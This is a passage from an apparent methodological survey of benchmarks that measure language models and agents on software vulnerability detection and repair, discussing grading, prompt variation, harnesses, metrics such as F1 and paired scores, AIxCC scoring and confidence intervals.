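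The bigger problems with human grading are that it takes a lot of expert time and is hard to repeat. In the AIxCC experiment, each agent's patches took a person-week to review, while the language models cost $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval. PatchBench's 11 agents produced about 1,950 patches that stopped the original PoC. At roughly 55 patches per person-week, reviewing them all would take about 35 weeks of expert time, while running the agents cost about $6,500.

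Reviewers also have to repeat the work for every new model. If the reviewers are different or have become stricter, the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. *PATCHEVAL* criticises VADER for this reason. Regrading a sample of old answers together with the new ones would show whether the standard had shifted, but it would take more expert time.

### When a grader rejects a sound patch

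Any grader that uses a reference patch can penalize a working patch that differs from it. Text comparison does this constantly, and language-model judges also reject some working patches for this reason.

Comparing the program's behaviour is fairer, but the choice of behaviour matters. AutoPatchBench, a benchmark from Meta, compares the internal state of functions. Shen and colleagues argue that this can reject good patches, because two programs can produce the same results in different ways. In the array example, one developer might check the index inside the function and another might check it in every caller. With the second patch, the function never receives a negative index, so its internal state differs from the reference even though users would notice no difference. PatchBench therefore compares only the final output.

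Even final outputs can differ between two sound patches. Many of PatchBench's harmless inputs come from fuzzing and are probably malformed files that no ordinary program would create. One sound patch might report an error for such a file, while another might read as much of it as possible. The grader accepts only the reference patch's output, even when the project has never specified what should happen and other outputs would also be reasonable.

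The available evidence suggests that PatchBench's output comparison rarely rejects correct patches. Codex produced 18 patches that failed this comparison but passed every other check. Shen and colleagues inspected all 18 and found that none had repaired the vulnerability. Because the sample is small and comes from one agent, the true rate of wrongful rejections could still be as high as about 15%, but that would change Codex's overall score by little more than one percentage point. The 7% of accepted patches that were incomplete have a larger effect, so PatchBench is probably a little too lenient overall.

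A more serious risk is that the reference patch is wrong. For one flaw in Skia, a graphics library, the commit that a public dataset records as the fix only changed how the test program interprets its input. The PoC stopped working, but the flaw remained. Shen and colleagues checked every PatchBench task's reference patch by hand, discarded cases like this one, and removed unrelated changes from other patches.

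Incomplete fixes are harder to notice than wrong ones. Iranmanesh and colleagues found attacks that still worked after the official fix for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities they studied. Suppose a benchmark used the incomplete 2016 fix for plexus-utils as its reference and compared outputs as PatchBench does. An archive that writes a file to `target_EVIL` causes no sanitizer error in the vulnerable or the "fixed" version, so the grader would classify it as harmless. If an agent wrote the correct 2025 fix, the patched code would refuse to unpack that file, so its output would differ from the reference and the grader would reject the patch.

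P2Patch's evaluation avoids this by putting the attacks that the official fix does not block into a separate set of 66 PoCs. A patch can earn credit for blocking them, but whether it does so does not affect its score on the attacks that the official fix blocks. This requires someone to look for gaps in the official fix first. A safeguard that takes less work is to have experts review only the patches on which the automatic checks disagree, such as the 18 from Codex, and a random sample of those that passed every check.

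## How many prompts, hints and agent set-ups should be tested?

Even with correct labels and a sound grader, a model's score depends on how researchers phrase the question, what they tell the model about the flaw, and what they allow it to do. Papers use "multiple prompts" to describe variation in any of these, although each kind of variation tests something different.

| What varies | Example | What a change in score reveals |
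|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Is this code vulnerable?" or "Does this code have a security flaw?" | Whether phrasing affects the answer |
| Information | With or without a description of the flaw | How much the model needs to be told |
| Task | Give a verdict or write a patch | Which abilities the model has |
| Set-up | One attempt or five, with or without tools | How much the harness and budget contribute |

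Researchers can measure a model's sensitivity to wording only by rewording the prompt, which leaves the correct answer and the evidence for it unchanged. If a score rises when they add a description of the flaw, that isn't a sign of instability, because a human analyst would also do better with the extra information. VulnLLMEval's eight prompts vary only the task and the information provided, so they don't measure sensitivity to wording.

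### Seventeen prompts for the same code

SecLLMHolmes, a 2023 benchmark by Ullah and colleagues, tested eight models along eight dimensions: consistency over repeated runs, temperature, prompts, reasoning, type of vulnerability, difficulty, changes to the code, and performance on real projects. It used 228 pieces of code, of which 48 were written by hand, 30 came from real projects and 150 were altered versions.

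The study uses 17 prompts. Six ask directly for an answer, six have the model reason step by step, and five add MITRE's definition of the weakness. Some prompts in each group also give the model a role or include worked examples. The table shows how many of the 48 hand-written pieces of code GPT-4 judged correctly with some of these prompts.

| Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 27 |
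| Plain question, role of "helpful assistant" | 30 |
| Plain question, role of "security expert" | 28 |
| Plain question, worked example | 36 |
| Plain question, definition of the weakness | 38 |
| Security expert, with steps that human experts follow | 41 |
| Best of the 17 prompts | 43 |

The first three prompts come closest to rewordings of one request, and their results differ by only three items. Examples, definitions and instructions on how to proceed made a much bigger difference, but they didn't help every model, and no prompt was best for all models. CodeLlama 34B, for example, judged 29 of the 48 pieces correctly with the plain question and 20 of the 46 it answered with the expert steps.

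A prompt that works on one dataset may not work on another. Worked examples helped most models on the hand-written code but not on the code from real projects. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), which tested 22 models on the OWASP Benchmark, found that prompts without examples worked better.

To check consistency, Ullah and colleagues ran six prompts ten times each on four pieces of code. All the models changed their answer at least once at the recommended temperature of 0.2, and GPT-4 still did at temperature zero. For one of the four pieces, the function that reserves too little space for `&amp;`, GPT-4 recognised the vulnerability in none of the ten runs with the plain question, eight when told it was a "helpful assistant" and two when told it was a "security expert". The role clearly mattered for this item, even though it hardly changed the total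 over 48 items. Running each prompt only once could not have distinguished the effect of the role from chance.

### Changing the code instead of the prompt

Ullah and colleagues also made each of seven trivial changes to 12 pieces of code, such as renaming a function at random, inserting whitespace or adding code that never runs. When GPT-4 was prompted with the expert steps, its answer changed from correct to wrong on 12 of the 84 altered versions. This never happened with the plain question or with its best worked-example prompt.

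Some of the 12 losses may be due to chance. The researchers counted only answers that went from right to wrong, and a model that varies between runs will produce some of those even if the code stays the same. Rerunning the model on the unchanged code the same number of times would show how many to expect.

Deceptive changes had larger effects. When the researchers renamed vulnerable functions to "non_vulnerable" and asked the plain question, three models each lost eight or nine correct answers out of 12, while GPT-4 lost none.

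*SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) repeated the deceptive changes on six newer models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Misleading function names and useless safety checks still led them to wrong answers. The average relative change in accuracy ranged from about 4% for GPT-4o to 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the models' weighted F1 scores on the unaltered code were only 0.61 to 0.66, where guessing would give about 0.5. The models therefore had fewer correct answers to lose than more accurate models would. The code also came from BigVul, where most of the "vulnerable" labels that Risse and colleagues checked were wrong, so some of the changed answers may have been improvements.

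*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested 15 models on code rewritten to be harder to read but behave the same way. Detection often got worse, but it sometimes improved because the changes removed misleading clues. Models with built-in reasoning did better on the original code but were more sensitive to the changes.

### Is sensitivity to wording partly a grading error?

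Outside security, several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that small changes to a prompt could greatly affect models' scores and alter their ranking. In one case, labelling multiple-choice options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four models.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid grading caused much of this. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and graded the answers in two ways. The first method used the usual automatic rules, which for multiple-choice questions ignore the model's written answer and compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. For most open questions, the rules extract an answer from the text and compare it with the key. In the second method, another language model judged whether the written answer meant the same as the correct one.

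On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompt templates when automatic rules scored the answers, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model scored them, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

The rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the same four models. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

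| Benchmark | Automatic rules | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Automatic rules can work well. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, one study used a parser that recognises equivalent expressions, and the correlation over all seven models was 0.96 with either method.

Hua and colleagues make a good case that earlier work exaggerated the effect of wording on average scores. But the rankings on GPQA Diamond still varied considerably, and when people checked answers to 300 questions, only 73% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, with all 12 prompt templates. Changes in individual results mostly cancel out in an average over many questions, but they matter more for a benchmark like VulnRepairEval, which has only 23 items.

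The largest swings in Hua and colleagues' study came from comparing probabilities, so they may not apply to vulnerability benchmarks, which usually grade what the model writes. Rigid matching is still a problem for these benchmarks. For example, a grader that uses a regular expression to search for the word "vulnerable" will match "this code is not vulnerable" and miss "an attacker can overflow this buffer". If one prompt produces more replies of either kind, its score will change even if the model's judgement does not.

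A benchmark can reduce parsing errors by asking for a fixed final line, such as "VERDICT: YES", and reporting how many replies to each prompt the parser couldn't read. Researchers can then have a person or another model read those replies. SecLLMHolmes used GPT-4 to extract the verdicts, so rigid matching probably doesn't explain the differences in results between its prompts.

Yes/no verdicts may also be more sensitive to wording than science questions, because the model has to decide how much suspicion justifies a "yes". The 2025 study that repeated SecLLMHolmes's deceptive changes compared two step-by-step prompts on Llama 4, which had a weighted F1 score of 0.514 with one and 0.617 with the other. The higher-scoring prompt asked for "VULN: YES" or "VULN: NO", told the model to answer yes if there was "even one vulnerability", and had it name possible flaws first. The gain could therefore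 come from easier parsing, a lower threshold for answering yes, or better reasoning. To find out which, researchers would have to test each change to the prompt separately.

### How much to tell the model

CyberGym treats information as a separate variable. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe its four levels of information, each of which adds to the one before. The table's right-hand column gives a real situation similar to each level.

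| Level | What the agent receives | Similar real task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vulnerable source code | Searching for unknown flaws |
| 1 | Also a description of the flaw | Reproducing a written bug report |
| 2 | Also the output from the original crash | Reproducing a crash whose input is missing |
| 3 | Also the fixed code and the developers' patch | Attacking systems that lack a published fix |

García-Carrasco and colleagues used level 1, which they consider the most realistic because levels 2 and 3 give away part of the solution. That is a good reason to use level 1 to test how agents work from bug reports, but attackers also study published patches, so level 3 is realistic for testing how agents work from patches. A score is hard to interpret unless the level is stated. Testing one agent at several levels can also show why it fails. If it fails at level 0 and succeeds at level 1, it can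 probably build the input but has trouble finding the flaw.

*PATCHEVAL* makes a similar comparison for repair. Its full prompt includes the vulnerable function, details of the CVE and CWE, an earlier repair of the same type of weakness, and instructions to reason step by step. The table shows how many of the 230 vulnerabilities were repaired by ten models with this prompt and with three variants of it.

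| Prompt | Average | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 41.2 | 34 | 52 |
| Without reasoning instructions | 42.0 | 35 | 51 |
| Without vulnerability details and earlier repair | 25.2 | 21 | 30 |
| With up to five rounds of feedback | 93.5 | 65 | 122 |

In *PATCHEVAL*, the reasoning instructions made almost no difference on average. Removing the vulnerability details and the earlier repair reduced the number of successful repairs by over a third, but *PATCHEVAL* removed both together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The details may help a model understand the flaw or recall the published fix.

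Feedback more than doubled the number of repairs and changed how the models compared. DeepSeek-V3 made 41 repairs and o3 made 40 with the full prompt, but with feedback they made 65 and 113. A benchmark without feedback would not have shown this difference, which matters because developers normally test a patch and revise it.

However, the feedback came from the same tests that graded the patches, so a model could tailor its patch to those tests. The model also got several attempts, which would have raised its score even without useful feedback. A fairer design would grade with hidden tests, as P2Patch's evaluation does. Researchers could also let the model submit the same number of independent patches without feedback, to see how much the extra attempts contribute.

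### Harnesses

*PATCHEVAL* also ran three of the models in three agent harnesses. The numbers are again repairs out of 230, with the vulnerable functions given.

| Model | Alone | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 53 | 49 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 49 | 43 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44 | 45 | 40 | 6 |

DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than GPT-4.1 when the models were used on their own, but far worse in Claude Code. Of its 224 failures there, 218 were runs that exceeded the 30-minute limit. The researchers suspect that Claude Code works poorly with models it wasn't designed for. Testing DeepSeek-R1 only in Claude Code would badly underestimate its ability to write patches.

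Harnesses also differ in how much they depend on hints. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-agent made 53 repairs and OpenHands 49 when they received the vulnerable functions. When they had to find the functions themselves, SWE-agent made 32 and OpenHands 43.

The agent set-up still has a large effect with newer models. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 64.9% of CyberGym's level 1 tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 86.8% in NVIDIA's own harness, both without internet access. NVIDIA's harness handles submission separately from the model. It checks that the model's summary matches the described flaw, and resubmits successful inputs to rule out unreliable crashes.

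Codex reached 83.5% once it had instructions for CyberGym's submission format, but that run also had internet access. The format instructions may explain most of the gain, or the agent may have found useful information online. A run with the instructions but no internet access would show which explanation is right.

The best harness can also depend on how much the model reasons. Furgale and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With reasoning switched off, NVIDIA's harness beat a minimal one called PI by nine percentage points. At the highest reasoning setting, PI led by about two points, but with only 89 tasks that gap is too small to show that PI was better.

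No single harness is neutral, so researchers should choose harnesses based on what they want to measure. To compare models, they can run all of them in the same two or three harnesses. To estimate a model's best performance, they should use the strongest harness available for it. AI companies assessing whether a model is dangerous need this second kind of test, because an attacker can choose the harness too.

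### Time limits and attempts

A time limit can make scores depend on the speed of the hardware as well as the model's ability. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran a normal and a compressed version of Qwen3.8 27B three times each on four hard CyberGym tasks. The compressed version, which produces text almost twice as fast, succeeded in eight of 12 runs. The normal version succeeded in four, and seven of its runs hit the two-hour limit. Two of the compressed version's four additional successes would have taken too long at the slower speed. The other two would still have finished in time, so they probably reflect chance. Limits on tokens or cost would make the results depend less on hardware, although time still matters to people who need an answer quickly.

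The rule for counting attempts matters as well. Across all 360 runs in the study, the agents could submit as many inputs as they liked. The published figures imply three different success rates:

- 46% if only the first submission counts.
- 59% if only the last one counts, as in the official score.
- 61% if any successful submission counts.

The last two rates differ because in nine runs the agent found a working input but finished with one that failed. Additional attempts soon became less useful, and after two failures each further submission had only about a 3% chance of success.

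Restarting the agent several times can help more. If it solves a task in 30% of independent runs, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. That figure is reasonable to report if a grader can recognise the successful run in practice, but it isn't comparable with a score from a single run.

### Choosing the best prompt inflates the score

Suppose a model can't detect vulnerabilities and guesses at random on six yes/no items. With one prompt, it gets three right on average, or 50%. If researchers try five prompts, with the model guessing afresh each time, and report only the best result, the average rises to 4.4 right, or 73%. The model has a 44% chance of getting five or six items right on at least one of the five prompts.

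With 200 items, the best of five prompts would average only about 54%. Real prompts also tend to succeed and fail on the same items, which reduces the inflation further. But many vulnerability benchmarks report results for small groups of items. SecLLMHolmes has six hand-written items for each weakness type. Ullah and colleagues used those same six items to choose the best prompts for each type, from up to five candidates in each category, so some of the best results are probably due to luck. Their comparison of models on real projects is a much fairer test, because it used prompts already chosen on the hand-written code.

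Several reporting rules would prevent most of these problems:

- Fix the prompts before running the test, or choose them on separate items.
- Report the mean and the spread across rewordings, as well as the best result.
- Report different tasks and levels of information separately instead of averaging them.
- Repeat runs, even at temperature zero.
- State the harness and its version, the tools, internet access, limits on time and tokens, and which submission counts.

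Twelve rewordings are probably enough for a simple question, since Hua and colleagues got similar results on ARC-Challenge with 12 templates and with over 100. For agents, repeated runs matter more and take far more computing time. García-Carrasco and colleagues needed about 100 hours of computing for their 360 runs on ten tasks, and estimate that the full CyberGym suite would take roughly 100 times as long. A practical compromise is to run every task once and repeat a random sample of tasks several times to measure how much results vary between runs.

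## Which metrics should be reported?

Researchers must condense hundreds of graded answers into a few numbers, and their choice of metric can change which model ranks first.

### Counting the four outcomes

A yes/no verdict on a piece of code has four possible outcomes:

| | Model answers "vulnerable" | Model answers "not vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|
| Code is vulnerable | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a missed flaw |
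| Code is safe | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

The usual metrics are ratios of these counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of flaws that the model finds.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe code that the model flags.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

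Recall and the false positive rate each use only one row of the table, so they don't depend on how common flaws are. Precision and F1 mix the two rows and therefore do. Suppose a detector has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and scans 100,000 functions:

| Share of functions that are vulnerable | Flaws found | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% | 0.86 | 87.5% |
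| 3% | 2,400 | 4,850 | 33% | 0.47 | 94.6% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 0.03 | 95.0% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. In the last row, a developer would have to check about 63 alarms for each real flaw, yet accuracy is highest because nearly all the code is safe. F1 scores are comparable only if the test sets contain about the same share of vulnerable code.

### From 68% to 3%

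The best-known result from PrimeVul compares F1 scores on two test sets that differ in how common flaws are. Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on BigVul and measured an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul's test set but only 3.09% on PrimeVul's. They concluded that scores on BigVul greatly overstate what such models can do. Some of the drop must occur because flaws are rarer in PrimeVul, and the published figures are detailed enough to estimate how much.

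About 4.5% of the functions in BigVul are labeled vulnerable. If its test set has the same share, StarCoder2's accuracy of 96.20% and its F1 imply that it detected about 91% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the safe ones. In PrimeVul's test set, 2.7% of functions are vulnerable. With the same recall and false positive rate, StarCoder2 would have had an F1 of about 57% there. The lower share of vulnerable functions therefore explains roughly 11 of the 65 points by which its F1 fell between BigVul and PrimeVul.

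Most of the drop came from missed flaws, which their rarity can't explain. Judging from its accuracy and F1 on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 found only about 12 of the 695 flaws and raised about 71 false alarms. After retraining on PrimeVul, it found about 85 flaws, which gave the 18% F1 mentioned earlier.

Cleaner labels probably explain part of the rest. When Zhang and Chen retested detectors on BigVul's corrected labels, F1 fell by 4 to 27 points. CodeT5 lost the most, as its precision dropped from 94% to 48%. Its recall stayed at 83%, so label errors of this kind can't explain why StarCoder2 missed 98% of the flaws in PrimeVul.

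PrimeVul also removed duplicates and split the data by date. StarCoder2 may have learned quirks of BigVul that didn't help on other datasets. Ding and colleagues changed all of this at once, so the effect of each change is unknown. The causes overlap, because removing wrong "vulnerable" labels is one reason flaws are rarer in PrimeVul.

### Limiting false alarms

Ding and colleagues proposed the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S) for developers who can tolerate only a few false alarms. A trained detector rates how likely each function is to be vulnerable and flags those rated above a threshold. To calculate VD-S, researchers set the threshold so that the detector flags at most 0.5% of the safe functions, then measure the share of vulnerable functions it misses, so a lower VD-S is better.

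On PrimeVul's test set, the VD-S limit allows up to 126 false alarms. Under this limit, the retrained StarCoder2 missed 89.64% of the flaws and found 72. VD-S can rank detectors differently from F1. On BigVul, StarCoder2 had the highest F1 of five detectors but missed 69% of the flaws under the limit. CodeGen2.5 had a slightly lower F1, 67.30%, and missed 62%.

VD-S's 0.5% limit on the false positive rate is somewhat arbitrary, and Ding and colleagues expect the acceptable rate to vary. In a project with 100,000 functions and 100 flaws, the limit would still allow about 500 false alarms. VD-S also needs a score for every function, but a prompted language model usually just answers yes or no, which leaves no threshold to adjust. Researchers can instead report both recall and the false positive rate. *DREA* (2026), a paper on detection agents, does this and subtracts the false positive rate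 from recall to get Youden's J.

### Scoring pairs

PrimeVul also introduced paired evaluation for vulnerability detection. It contains 5,480 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. A model judges each function separately, and each pair has one of four outcomes:

- Correct (P-C): the model flags only the vulnerable version.
- Both vulnerable (P-V): it flags both versions.
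- Both benign (P-B): it flags neither.
- Reversed (P-R): it flags only the repaired version.

A program that always answers "vulnerable" gets an F1 of 0.67 on such pairs, as it does on VulnLLMEval. But it gets no pair right, and *AEGIS* (2026) points out that its false positive rate is 100%.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, subtract the share of pairs a program reverses from the share it gets right to remove the effect of luck. They call the result the net score. A program that flags every function with the same probability *p* gets a share *p*(1 − *p*) of pairs right and reverses the same share, so its net score is zero on average. For a coin toss, both shares are 25%.

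The net score is also equal to recall minus the false positive rate:

(P-C + P-V) − (P-V + P-R) = P-C − P-R.

The first bracket is the share of vulnerable versions that the model flags, and the second is the share of repaired versions that it flags. On pairs, the net score therefore equals both Youden's J and a metric that *AEGIS* calls VP-S.

The net score changes the interpretation of an early result. Ding and colleagues described GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, as no better than a random guess because it got only 12.94% of pairs right, compared with 22.70% for random guessing. But random guessing also reversed 24.65% of pairs, while GPT-4 reversed only 8.33%. GPT-4 got 73 pairs right and reversed 47, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. GPT-4 seems to have had a slight ability to tell the versions apart, although it gave both the same answer in most pairs.

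### How recent models do on pairs

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested models from 2025 and 2026 on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. They gave the models only the function. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Neither flagged | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 0.590 |
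| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8% | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 0.524 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 but gets fewer than half as many pairs right as Grok 4.3. Its F1 is high because it flags nearly all code as vulnerable. Across seven models and six benchmarks, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions in a pair, and 0.16 with how often it got the pair right.

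The share of correct pairs can also be misleading on its own. Qwen3 8B, a small model, scores higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on that measure but reverses far more pairs, so its net score is lower. Researchers should therefore report all four outcomes.

These results don't show how well the models would do with more context, and the earlier audits suggest that many flaws can't be confirmed from the function alone. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) gave agents access to the whole repository. One agent looked for suspicious statements, and a second checked each of them. The table shows the results on 200 PrimeVul pairs. For the last column, the agent also had to identify a statement that performs the unsafe operation and give an explanation of it that another model accepted.

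| Model | Correct pairs | Correct for the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29.5% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 23.5% | 17.5% |

In Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, Claude Opus 4.8 got only 9% of 200 PrimeVul pairs right. Opus 5.5 did better in Pinzger and colleagues' test, and the newer model, the repository and the two-agent design could each have contributed to the improvement. Opus 5.5 still flagged 54% of the repaired functions. Pinzger and colleagues count all of these as false alarms, though some may have been about other, real flaws.

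*TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs right, far above the other published scores. The score may be this high because the model saw both versions of each function together. Fixes usually add code, and the repaired function was the longer one in 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, so a program that compared the two versions could do very well by calling the shorter one vulnerable. Other researchers should reproduce the result before anyone relies on it.

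### Attempts and costs for agents

An agent's success rate per attempt doesn't show how reliable it is on each task. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, while a second has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both succeed in 50% of attempts. With five attempts per task, the first still solves 50% of tasks, but the second solves 97% at least once. If all five attempts have to succeed, the first scores 50% and the second 3%.

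If researchers run each task several times and publish every result, a benchmark can provide both the share of tasks an agent solves at least once and the share it solves every time. The first figure matters for an attacker who can quickly test each exploit and needs only one success, while the second matters for a maintainer who wants to merge patches with little review.

The budget matters as well. Shi and colleagues measured how often agents found a flaw, triggered it and repaired it on 615 CyberGym-E2E tasks, with different limits on spending per task:

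| Model | $1 | $5 | $10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 17.4% | 22.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 14.5% | 20.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 comes last at every limit because it costs more per token, and more than half of its runs hit the $10 limit. Without the limit it did much better, though the other two models might have improved as well. A table like this lets readers find the results for the budget they can afford.

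Cost per solved task combines price and success in one number. It should include the cost of failed attempts, and researchers need to say what counts as solved. AIxCC's closing presentation puts the cost of the competition's final at about $152 per success, out of $359,000 spent. A success could be a PoC, a patch, a judgement on someone else's report, or a set of linked findings, so $152 is not the price of a repaired vulnerability. Seven systems worked on the same challenges and together patched 43 different known vulnerabilities. Dividing the total by 43 gives about $8,300 per patched vulnerability, 55 times the reported figure. This overstates the cost for a single system, because the teams duplicated each other's work.

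### Weighting flaws by severity or money

A plain success rate counts a crash in a rarely used tool the same as a flaw that exposes every customer's password. Benchmark builders can weight tasks by severity, using the scores in public vulnerability records. BountyBench, a benchmark with 40 tasks from 25 projects, uses dollar values instead. Its flaws come from bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay people who report vulnerabilities.

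Dollar values are easy to understand and can be compared with the cost of running an agent. However, a few large payments can dominate the total. If one flaw is worth $10,000 and nine others are worth $100 each, an agent that finds only the expensive flaw solves 10% of the tasks but earns 92% of the money. Luck on that one task therefore has a large effect on the total. Payments also reflect how much an organisation can afford, so a flaw in a volunteer-run library may do great harm but earn nothing. A benchmark that weights tasks by dollar value should also report the unweighted success rate.

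### AIxCC's points

AIxCC combined several abilities into one score. According to AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a team's score for each challenge was

*A* × (*V* + *P* + *S* + *B*), where *A* = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴.

The four terms in brackets are points for different kinds of work:

- *V*: 2 points for each vulnerability that the system proves with a working PoC.
- *P*: 6 points for each successful patch.
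- *S*: 1 point for correctly judging whether a report from a code-scanning tool is valid.
- *B*: up to 7 points for correctly linking findings about the same vulnerability, or the same amount deducted for wrong links.

Points for the first three fell steadily to half their full value by the deadline, and this decline also reduced the value of links. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers based the weights on how much developer time each result saves or wastes, without considering severity.

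The multiplier *A* penalises wrong submissions, and *r* is the share of a team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. For example, a system that submits a PoC and a patch halfway through the allowed time gets 1.5 points for the PoC, 4.5 for the patch and 3 for linking them correctly, for a total of 9 points from three accurate submissions. If it also submits three patches that don't fix anything, *r* is 0.5, *A* is 0.9375, and the score falls to 8.4.

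The penalty for inaccurate submissions is small at first but grows quickly as accuracy falls. A system loses 6% of its points if half its submissions are accurate, 13% if 40% are, and 41% if only 20% are. Patches that fail the functional tests don't count as inaccurate, because developers often revise a patch after seeing test results.

*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), a report on the winning system, breaks down the final scores. The table shows the top six teams.

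| Team | Total | Accuracy | Flaws found | Points for finding | Points for patches | Points for links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | 43 | 79.7 | 171.1 | 136.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | 28 | 52.5 | 101.2 | 65.3 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | 34 | 58.1 | 110.3 | 53.6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | 28 | 54.8 | 77.6 | 28.3 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | 28 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 25.3 |
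| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | 41 | 70.4 | 14.2 | 11.0 |

The team 42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many flaws as the winner but came sixth because it produced few patches. The total score is therefore a poor guide for someone who wants a system only for finding flaws. The accuracy multiplier also put Trail of Bits ahead of Theori for second place. Without it, Theori would have had about 227 points and Trail of Bits 220.

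### Is it better to report more metrics?

VulnLLMEval's sixth criterion, holistic metrics, favours benchmarks that report several metrics. The AIxCC breakdown, for example, lets readers see when a team is good at finding flaws but poor at patching them, and apply their own weights. A competition needs a total score to award prizes, and the total also gives teams a reason to work on every task. A benchmark rarely needs a total score, and if it publishes one, it should publish the components too.

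Reporting more metrics doesn't necessarily give readers more information. Once we know how many vulnerable and safe items a test set has, recall and the false positive rate determine precision, accuracy, F1 and Youden's J, so reporting those four as well adds nothing new. The four pair outcomes do add information, because they show whether a model gives both versions the same answer. In a patching benchmark, text-similarity scores such as ROUGE-L and CodeBLEU don't make up for never running the patches.

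An extra metric is worth reporting if it could change someone's decision. Recall, the false positive rate and the pair outcomes meet this criterion for detection. For agents, so do the success rates for finding and repairing flaws, how often the agents submit wrong results, and the cost.

### Confidence intervals

All of these numbers need a margin of error. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For small benchmarks, the Wilson interval works better than the simpler textbook formula. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the interval is

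(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The best model on VulnRepairEval repaired 5 of 23 vulnerabilities, so *p* is 0.217. The 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate is (0.301 ± 0.188) / 1.167, or about 10% to 42%. By the same formula, a model that repaired none of the 23 could still have a true success rate of up to 14%.

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many tasks, and a margin of five percentage points either way can require about 385 tasks. The real uncertainty is often greater, because this calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, and vulnerabilities from the same project tend to resemble each other. It also leaves out wrong labels and grading errors.

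To compare two models on the same tasks, researchers should look at the tasks that only one of them solved. Suppose a second model repaired everything the first did and five more. Under a standard sign test, two equally good models would have a 6% chance of a split at least that one-sided. The second model would need six extra repairs, with no losses, to get below the usual 5% threshold, which is a lead of 26 percentage points on a benchmark with 23 tasks.

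Even benchmarks with hundreds of pairs often can't separate similar models. When Cichoń and Dmitruk ranked seven models on each of six benchmarks, only 3 of the 36 gaps between adjacent models were statistically clear. They recommend ranking one model above another only if the confidence interval for the difference between them excludes zero.

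## How do existing benchmarks compare on the criteria?

Most papers that introduce a benchmark include a table comparing it with earlier ones. Their authors tend to choose criteria on which their own benchmark does well.

### The authors' own tables

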